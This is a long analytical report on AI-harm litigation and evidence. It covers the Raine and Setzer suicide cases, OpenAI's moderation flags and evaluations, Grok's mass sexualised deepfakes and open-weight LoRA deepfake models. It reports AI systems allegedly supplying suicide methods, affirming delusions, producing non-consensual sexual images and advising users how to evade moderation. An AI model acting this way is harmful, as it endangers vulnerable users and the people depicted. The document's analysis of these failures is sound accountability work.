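JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two sides in the Setzer case agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and KION reported that the terms were not immediately available. Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings. A settlement may be the best outcome for a family, but it also means that no court will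 compare the allegations with the company's records.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That was about 20 months after Setzer's death and a year after the lawsuit.

### From Adam Raine's death to a new model

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His father, Matthew, told a Senate hearing that the family had no idea Adam was suicidal. When they got into his phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. Matthew testified that he and his wife had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool and that its dangers "were not on our radar" (Raine, 2025). According to The Independent, the parents then spent ten days reading thousands of messages.

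| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after the death |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Adam Raine dies | 0 |
| About April 18 | His parents find the conversations | About 7 |
| August 26 | They sue OpenAI, which publishes a post about its safeguards the same day | 137 |
| September 2 | OpenAI announces a 120-day plan | 144 |
| September | OpenAI introduces parental controls | 172 at most |
| October 3 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress | 175 |
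| November 25 | OpenAI files its answer to the lawsuit | 228 |

The longest wait before these changes was the roughly four months between the parents' discovery and the lawsuit. OpenAI then moved fairly quickly, releasing the model update 38 days after the lawsuit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the September plan included sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company said followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

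The lawsuit probably wasn't the only reason for this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 earlier in August, it wrote that it was already working on better tests for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The dates are consistent with OpenAI speeding up existing work after a family went public, but also with OpenAI releasing the update in October anyway.

The news reached OpenAI in this form only because Adam's parents could open his phone. If it had stayed locked, or if Adam had deleted his conversations, they might have kept believing that ChatGPT had only helped him with geometry. A coroner has to establish how someone died, which seldom requires reading months of chat history.

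Once Adam's parents had the conversations, connecting them to a developer was easy, since OpenAI both trains the model and runs the app. Identifying the exact version is harder. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o, so that update can't have contributed to his death. In his last weeks he was probably using the earlier version, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update. His family's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive, but OpenAI was describing the updated version.

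### The allegations and OpenAI's defence

The *First Amended Complaint* by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. The lawyers quote many of the messages, so the dispute is less about whether ChatGPT produced those words than about their context and whether they caused his death.

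A large part of the complaint is about what OpenAI's software could detect. The company's moderation system scores messages and images for signs of self-harm and other dangers. Edelson PC alleges that:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It was more than 50% confident about 181 of them and more than 90% confident about 23.
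- The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- The last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed the means of his death, received a self-harm score of 0%.
- OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although they routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

OpenAI offers a version of its moderation software to outside programmers, so the lawyers could have produced these figures by running Adam's messages through it themselves. If they did, the figures show what the software could detect, but not that a warning appeared inside the company while he was alive. Even if a warning did appear, an employee may not have read it.

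The flags were also a small fraction of Adam's messages. By Edelson PC's count, he was having more than 300 exchanges a day with ChatGPT by April, or over 2,100 a week. Twenty flags would be about 1% of a week's exchanges. Software that judged each message separately would have detected an occasional worrying remark among questions about homework and music. The pattern was obvious only to someone who added up the flags for one account over several months.

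On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in general terms that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that content it should have blocked sometimes got through because the classifier (the software that scores messages) underestimated how serious it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds and looking for ways to make the model remember a suicidal statement when the same person started a new chat. It didn't concede that these faults had caused Adam's death.

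In the complaint, Edelson PC also blames OpenAI's written instructions for its models. The firm alleges that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to stay in the conversation and let the user feel heard. In February 2025, the lawyers say, OpenAI removed suicide from its list of prohibited subjects and told the model to take extra care instead. One argument for such changes is that a flat refusal may leave a desperate person feeling more alone. The family objects that OpenAI also told the model not to encourage self-harm, and in a long conversation, keeping someone company can turn into agreeing with them.

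OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer, filed in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's claims that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product, because its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

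The misuse argument may have some legal force, but it does little to explain the design. If OpenAI had expected nobody to discuss suicide with ChatGPT, it wouldn't have needed rules for those discussions. The argument about his history is stronger. Someone who was already suicidal might have died without ChatGPT, perhaps sooner, or might have lived if it had responded differently. The transcripts can help a jury judge which is most likely, but no document can prove it.

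### The later lawsuits

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had driven people, some with no earlier mental health problems, to suicide and harmful delusions (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together before one judge, which lets the families share evidence and avoids conflicting rulings. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August, almost 16 months after Adam Raine's death, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who would lead the families' side.

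In one of the delusion cases, a ChatGPT user, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams was a bystander in Perrow's terms, and had no chatbot conversation of her own to report. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had helped build a world for Soelberg that was "flooded with conspiracies against him", as quoted by Courthouse News. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to put this case on hold while the California ones went ahead, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

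State governments also began suing OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued in June, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. The states mainly alleged that OpenAI had advertised its products as safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). This avoids the hardest question in the Raine case, because a state can try to prove that a company misled its customers without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Texas sued later in October, and in November Oregon asked for at least $2 billion (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

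The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of harms, because a suit depends on whether a family finds the conversations, can bear to make them public and can get a lawyer to take the case. Publicity also encourages other families to look, so lawsuits could rise even while the product is getting safer.

### What developers can learn from usage logs

Without waiting for a lawsuit, a developer can search its own logs for conversations like those in the complaints, estimate how common they are and check whether a new model handles them better. OpenAI published the results of such a search in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025), so even a very small percentage of users is a lot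 of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, if there are 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible excessive emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added together. They also don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. Some people become psychotic or suicidal every week, and some of them will be talking to ChatGPT when it happens.

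To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of distress and how the model should respond, and asked outside clinicians to review them. It then looked for matches among real ChatGPT conversations. The company warned that these conversations were so rare that small differences in method could change the results considerably.

When a condition is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 70 of 100,000 users (0.07%) really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier correctly recognises 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It will flag 69 real cases and about 999 false ones. Only about one flag in 15 is right, and counting the flags would put the share at 1.07%, some 15 times too high. OpenAI could correct for this if it knew the error rates precisely, but it published neither those rates nor a range of uncertainty.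 Classifiers also miss people, especially those who hint at what they mean or describe a delusion so calmly that it reads like an ordinary story.

OpenAI also reported that its October model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines than the August version of GPT-5. The claim has several kinds of support:

- In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders judged 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77%.
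- In a similar test about other mental health problems, the share rose from 27% to 92%.
- Clinicians who compared answers about self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used.

The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the scores depend partly on who does the scoring. OpenAI also wrote the guidelines, chose the test conversations and built the automated graders. It reported the improvement in everyday use only as a percentage reduction. Drops from 10% to 3% and from 1% to 0.3% are both 70% reductions, but with more than a million people in the group every week, they would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer.

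The most useful result for later users may be a change in OpenAI's testing. The company said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for every new model. So until October 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4's release, it had no standard release test for encouraging a delusion. Tests by outsiders also had gaps. Ortutay (2025) reports that a study in *Psychiatric Services*, published on the day of the Raine lawsuit, found that three popular chatbots generally avoided the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. Separate questions like these can't reproduce a relationship that develops over thousands of messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new evaluations that come closer by simulating extended conversations about mental health.

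Searching for a known danger has an obvious limit, which is that the developer must already know what to look for. Anthropic described a tool called Clio in December 2024 that looks for patterns nobody has specified in advance, and does so without employees reading the conversations:

1. Claude writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out anything that could identify the user.
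2. Other software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and gives the group a title and description, again leaving out private details.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, because a description of a tiny group might give someone away.
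5. Claude sorts the remaining groups under broader headings, and employees browse the result.

If several hundred people started telling Claude that it had revealed a secret mission to them, Clio could group those conversations under a title describing the claim before anyone thought to search for it. A single user's unusual delusion would be dropped at the fourth step, however dangerous it was. Clio also summarises conversations one at a time, so a user's decline over six months of separate chats may look like many unremarkable requests for advice.

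*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, used a privacy-preserving method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs or judgement, such as those in which Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations contained severe examples. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so developers that rely on thumbs-up ratings to find this kind of harm may miss it.

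Reading users' conversations more closely can also lead to lawsuits. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 after it emerged that outside contractors review conversations. OpenAI now faces lawsuits for letting people read private conversations as well as for failing to act on what such conversations contained.

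### Why death statistics can't settle the question

Finding out whether suicide has become more common among people who use chatbots requires a baseline for comparison. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users die by suicide at about the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, that is 72,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Many of those people will have talked to it shortly before they died, because they talked to it every week.

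If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, from 9 to 9.09 per 100,000, there would be 720 more deaths a year, over ten times as many as in the collision near Washington in January 2025. If the deaths are independent of one another, the yearly total will typically vary by chance by about 270, the square root of 72,000. An increase of 720 is 2.7 times that, so a statistician who knew exactly how many deaths to expect would probably notice it.

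Nobody knows the expected number that precisely. National suicide rates often change by more than 1% from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to chatbots. ChatGPT's users are also not a random sample of humanity, and their growth from 800 million to 900 million a week by February 2026 would add 9,000 expected deaths even if no user's risk rose. Nobody could pick out the 720 deaths among changes like these.

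The figure of 720 is also a net effect. For example, ChatGPT might contribute to 2,000 deaths and prevent 1,280 by persuading people to call a friend or a helpline. A study that correctly measured the net effect would still miss most of the deaths that a better model could prevent.

An A/B test of two versions of ChatGPT could avoid some of these problems. OpenAI would need about 17 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in suicide rates by the usual statistical standards. To detect a 1% difference, it would need about 1.7 billion in each group, which is more users than it has. It would also have to find out which users had died, and a developer can usually see only that an account is no longer being used.

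This is why single transcripts matter. A transcript shows what the person wrote, how the chatbot replied and at what point a different reply was possible, and engineers can give the same messages to a new model to see whether it does better. The TWA near miss was similar, in that one good account was enough to learn the lesson. But families and lawyers look for transcripts after a death and publish the ones that seem to explain it. They have no reason to publish a conversation that made somebody feel better. We therefore couldn't work out from even a thousand published transcripts how often chatbots cause suicides, or whether they prevent more than they cause.

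### Detection or the decision to act

In the Raine case, both sides describe a system that detected danger many times. The family's lawyers count 377 flagged messages. OpenAI, in its defence, counts more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help, which it would probably not have done if it had classified his messages as being about something else. If the lawyers' figure is right, the 0% score for the last photograph was a failure of detection, but it came after months in which the software had detected enough to respond to. Edelson PC alleges that when Adam mentioned suicide, ChatGPT expressed concern and then continued discussing it with him, and that when he asked about methods, it gave him information.

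Deciding what else to do is difficult. On the assumptions above, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's users die by suicide in an average week, while 1.2 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if everyone who died had shown these signs that week, they would make up only about one in 870 of the people who did. Calling the police about all of them would send officers to a huge number of people who were not about to die, and might discourage others from disclosing suicidal thoughts. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*.

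That is a good argument against automatic calls to the police, but a much weaker one against milder measures. A chatbot can refuse to assess a method of suicide without predicting a death, and the refusal does little harm to a user who is merely curious. OpenAI could also have passed the conversation to a more careful model or told a parent. It introduced both measures within weeks of the lawsuit, which makes it hard to believe that they were technically infeasible in the spring.

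Other cases against OpenAI raise the same problem at later points in the chain:

- A woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her ex-boyfriend's account, and that an employee restored it the next day despite chats that named people he was stalking. She says that she sent the company a notice of abuse in November 2025. OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.
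- In lawsuits over a shooting, the victims' lawyers allege that the company did nothing when the attacker opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and Sam Altman apologised publicly, as Edelson PC (2026) recounts.
- Paul Hebert, who says ChatGPT caused him psychological harm, alleges that he sent OpenAI four notifications about suicide in 2025 and got no response, Tech Observer reported.

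Apart from OpenAI's acknowledgement about the police, these claims are contested or untested. They also come from a skewed sample. Lawyers prefer cases in which the company ignored a warning, because those are the ones they can win. If OpenAI's software had missed a suicidal user completely, there would be no flags to count and the lawsuit would probably be weaker, so the court files will tend to make detection look better than it is.

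For suicide, the evidence still suggests that the failure was mainly in deciding to act, since OpenAI had been measuring the danger for years and its software could recognise many of the signs. For delusions, the failure seems to be more one of detection. A user who believes he has made a great discovery may sound happy, and he is unlikely to use any of the words that a self-harm filter is designed to detect.

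## Sexual deepfakes from Grok and from modified open-weight models

Unlike the evidence in the suicide cases, which lay in private conversations, the sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok made in December 2025 and January 2026 appeared in public on the social network X. Grok's own account posted them, so anyone who saw one knew that AI had made it and which company to complain to. Other people make sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people) by running open-weight models on their own computers. A woman who finds such an image of herself may have only the image as evidence of how it was made and whose model made it.

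### How many images Grok made

Users of X can ask the Grok account to alter a photograph, and it replies publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers began asking it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. Interest surged on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between that day and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

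The three New York Times reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual. People then checked a selection. At least 41% met both criteria, which scales up to 1.8 million of the full set of images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million of the 4.6 million images in that period were sexualised.

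With a sample of that size, the sampling error on the 65% would be less than one percentage point, but the definition matters far more. CCDH included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include the image of Musk in a bikini. The totals are not counts of victims, because neither method could show whether the person in a picture was real or had agreed to it, and one woman might appear in hundreds of images.

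The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and age is hard to judge from a picture.

Two earlier counts are broadly consistent with the Times estimate. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh recorded about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, not far from the 200,000 a day that the Times estimate implies. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on January 5, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. Outsiders could make all these estimates within weeks because Grok was posting in public. They could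 not do the same for Grok's separate app and website, where people generate images in private.

### How X and xAI responded

xAI owned X at the time, so a victim who reported a picture to X was telling the developer's own company. Fortune (2026) reported that many victims said their reports went unanswered and the images stayed up.

The company may have drawn the opposite conclusion from its traffic figures. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and outsiders can't tell how much they contributed, but anyone judging Grok by traffic that week would have thought it was doing very well. OpenAI had the same problem with its thumbs-up ratings.

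| Date in 2026 | X and xAI | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gives X until January 9 to explain how it is protecting users |
| January 8–9 | They limit Grok's image generation on X to paying users | |
| January 12 | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | They say Grok's account will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing | |
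| January 26 | | The European Commission opens an investigation |

The first restriction covered only X. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone Grok app still let people generate pictures without a subscription. The second restriction applied to paying users as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), but it too covered only X. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the second restriction and continued to investigate. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into X.

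Indonesia blocked Grok, and India ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

The first restriction came three days after Ofcom contacted X and a day before Ofcom's deadline, but also during a public outcry, so it isn't clear what prompted it. The company later said it had "acted promptly" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Two weeks is fast compared with the months that the Raine family's case took, but Grok posted over four million images in the first nine days, and X removed images more slowly than Grok made them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, the image remained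 available at its direct web address.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms such as X to identify risks from their services in advance and reduce them. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. She also cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

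### What later tests found

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after the second restriction. They uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. In the first round, on January 14–16, Grok carried out 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua. In 31 cases it did so despite a warning that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 after the reporter said the picture would be used to humiliate the person.

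The tests showed that Grok could still make these images in private conversations, but the reporters chose their requests to probe its limits, so 45 out of 55 isn't the rate for ordinary use. On X itself, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

xAI hosts Grok, so it could have restricted the app and website in the same way as X. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) says that xAI promised to block pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". But Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. According to Virginia's lawsuit, state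 investigators also found the moderation inconsistent, and Grok's responses included advice to users on how to get around it.

### Where the legal cases stand

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed the AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. It faces regulators and plaintiffs on both sides of the Atlantic:

- Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October 2026, nine months after it began. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that it has narrowed the case to illegal content. Along the way it found an unrelated fault in how X kept pornography from children, and X corrected it immediately.
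- The European Commission's investigation was still pending in early December.
- In September, a federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.
- Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, the first American states to do so over Grok's images. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safety.
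- More than a dozen individuals have sued, Claims Journal reports. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato wants a court to order permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

In its published defences, xAI says that users deliberately broke its terms and worked around its safeguards. Against Asato, it argues that obviously fictitious AI content can't breach anyone's privacy. These defences don't rely on doubt about which model made the pictures. xAI has also taken action against users, beginning with a man it sued in July over images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

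A proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, claims that xAI uses abusive images generated by Grok as training data. If this unproven allegation is true, the feedback could increase the harm by making each new image easier to produce.

Financial risk may get more of the developer's attention than the victims' reports did. Clubic reported that SpaceX, in its stock market listing documents, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. New bans add to the pressure. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December, and a federal judge refused to block a similar ban in Minnesota, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

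### Deepfake models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight image model gives up most of this control upon release. Two especially popular families of these models are Stable Diffusion from Stability AI and Flux from Black Forest Labs. Both turn a written description into a picture, and people can train them further to draw a particular style, object or person.

The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000, they contain 128,000 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. Training an add-on takes a small number of photographs and a good home computer. The resulting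 file is easy to share, but it works only with a suitable base model.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how many of these variants were publicly available. They first collected every model on the hosting site Civitai that makers had tagged "Celebrity", a tag used almost entirely for realistic pictures of identifiable people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with 14.9 million total downloads. Most were LoRA add-ons. Makers uploaded almost 2,400 new ones in December 2024.

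Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted individual women, mostly actresses and musicians. But over 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers found tags such as "sexy" on about one in seven models and "nude" on only 0.2%. They suspect that the models' makers avoided explicit labels to get past the site's rules. That seems likely, but it means nobody can say how many of the 34,439 models were used to make sexual images. The researchers chose not to generate any images with the models for ethical reasons.

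For the second part of the study, Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and the larger site Hugging Face for variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They dropped the rarely downloaded ones and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were designed to depict identifiable people. These made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the variants of the newer Flux, and 96% of them depicted women.

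The study surely missed many variants, because it covered only public ones and its second part couldn't find any whose name left out the base model. Download counts also don't measure how many images people made. Outsiders could estimate the number of images from Grok to within a factor of two, but there isn't even a rough estimate for these models.

### Where knowledge of the base model disappears

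A picture made this way passes through several hands before the victim sees it:

1. The developer publishes the base model. It may see how often people download the model, but not what they do with it.
2. Someone trains an add-on to draw a particular person. He knows which base model he used, but has no need to tell the developer.
3. He uploads it to a hosting site. The page may name the base model, and this is often the last public record of the connection.
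4. Another person downloads the add-on and runs it at home, perhaps combined with others or merged into a different variant. No company keeps a log of what he makes.
5. He shares a picture. Some programs write the model's name into the image file, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and many websites remove such data when people upload images.
6. The victim, or somebody who knows her, finds the picture.

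By the last step, the victim may recognize that AI made the picture and even guess who is responsible. She probably doesn't know whether it came from Stable Diffusion, Flux or a commercial app, and would gain little by finding out. She needs the website to take the picture down and the police to find the person who made it. A report to Stability AI would help later victims more than her, so the developer can't expect many such reports.

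### Tracing a variant to its base model

The simplest way to trace a variant is to ask its maker which model it came from. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from and say whether they trained it further, merged it, compressed it or made an add-on, and the site links these declarations into family trees. But uploaders can leave the field blank or fill it in wrongly, and the trees don't include variants shared elsewhere. In the second part of Hawkins and colleagues' study, 197 of the deepfake variants were on Hugging Face and 1,884 were on Civitai.

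Researchers have also developed statistical tests that check whether one model derives from another without relying on anyone's honesty. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that classifies a suspect model as derived from its supposed parent if its answers resemble the parent's significantly more than unrelated models' answers do. The test requires only the ability to send both models questions.

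They tried the test on more than 600 models. Of the matches it reported, 90–95% were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real matches (its recall). Those are good results for a first screening, but precision falls when real matches are rare. If the researchers tested equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, with 85% recall and 92.5% precision, the test wrongly flagged about 7% of the unrelated pairs. At those rates, an investigator who tested 1,000 suspect models, of which only 50 came from the parent, would get about 43 correct matches and 66 false ones.

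*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives firmer answers but requires the weights of both models. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should resemble each other only by chance. The test generates altered copies of each model that would have been equally likely if the two were unrelated, then checks whether the originals resemble each other more than the copies do. The result is an exact p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would look at least this similar. An investigator who accepts only p-values below 0.001 will wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a thousand. The test identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models, and it still worked when one model had been trained for much longer.

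These exact results depend on assumptions about how the models were built and trained. If someone has disguised a copy or changed its design, the paper proposes a different test, which matches the models' internal activity. *Stemma* (2026) needs less access to the suspect model. It uses only that model's written answers and the parent model's internal scores for each possible next word. But it assumes that nobody is trying to evade the test, which the maker of an abusive variant might well do.

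All three are tests for language models, and their error rates may not carry over to image generators. A LoRA add-on offers an easier clue, because its matrices must have the right dimensions to fit the base model. An investigator can use those dimensions to narrow the search to a family of models, though rarely to one version.

The larger obstacle is that each of these methods starts with a suspect model, or at least a model file, while a victim has only a picture. The tests would help police who had seized a computer, or a host that wanted to check what its users had uploaded.

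### What a developer can do after release

A developer that does learn of the harm can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, though it can filter sexual images out of the training data for its next model. A sexual deepfake requires a model that can draw both nudity and a particular face, and filtering makes nudity harder to draw. But further training can restore that ability, and people can keep using the old model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues did their research.

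A developer can also change its licence to forbid sexual deepfakes. This gives it better grounds to demand that a host take down a modified version of its model, but a new licence generally covers only new releases, and the people most likely to break it are anonymous. xAI can look up the account behind a Grok image, but Stability AI has no such record for an image made on someone's own computer.

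Putting pressure on the hosts is more promising because relatively few people upload the variants. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 uploaders of "Celebrity" models, one of whom had uploaded 975. Among the hosts, Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without explicit consent but seemed to wait for complaints before acting. Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people on its pages but didn't clearly forbid models that could make them.

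Civitai was stricter about models depicting children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models for realistic depictions of minors. This suggests that hosts can keep out many such models by checking uploads in advance. Removing a model later is less effective because many people may already have a copy. The "Celebrity" models averaged about 430 downloads each.

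### The case for open weights

Most people who adapt these models aren't making deepfakes. Even among the Flux variants in the study, about seven in ten had another purpose. Grok produced such images even though its weights were closed. According to Conger and colleagues, its output in a few days exceeded the collections on specialised deepfake sites. One of the largest such sites had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

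Openness also helps investigators. A downloaded model never changes silently, so outside testers could show that some companies were serving altered versions of Llama. If a victim's lawyer knows which version produced a picture, an expert can, without the developer's permission, run the same file years later, look inside it and test whether a proposed safeguard would have worked. The independence test requires published weights.

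Research on closed services often depends on the company's goodwill. X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexual images on the platform, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it collected data from X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending when the group published its estimate of how many sexual images Grok had generated.

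These benefits help researchers and could help a developer build a safer next model, but they do much less for the person in the picture. An expert can examine an open model in as much detail as she likes, but someone first has to establish which model made the image, and the copies already on people's computers will keep working whatever she finds.

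## Job applicants rejected by screening software

Unlike a woman who finds a deepfake of herself, a rejected job applicant may not know that she has been wronged. She usually gets a short email or no reply at all, and can't tell whether a recruiter, a fixed rule or a model made the decision. She also doesn't know whom else the employer rejected. Screening software could therefore discriminate against her dozens of times without giving her any clear reason to complain.

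### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, began applying in 2017 for jobs at companies that used Workday, whose software collects and sorts applications. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some of the rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that nobody had read the applications. But an employer's own rule, such as rejecting everyone without a certain licence, can produce rejections just as quickly without AI.

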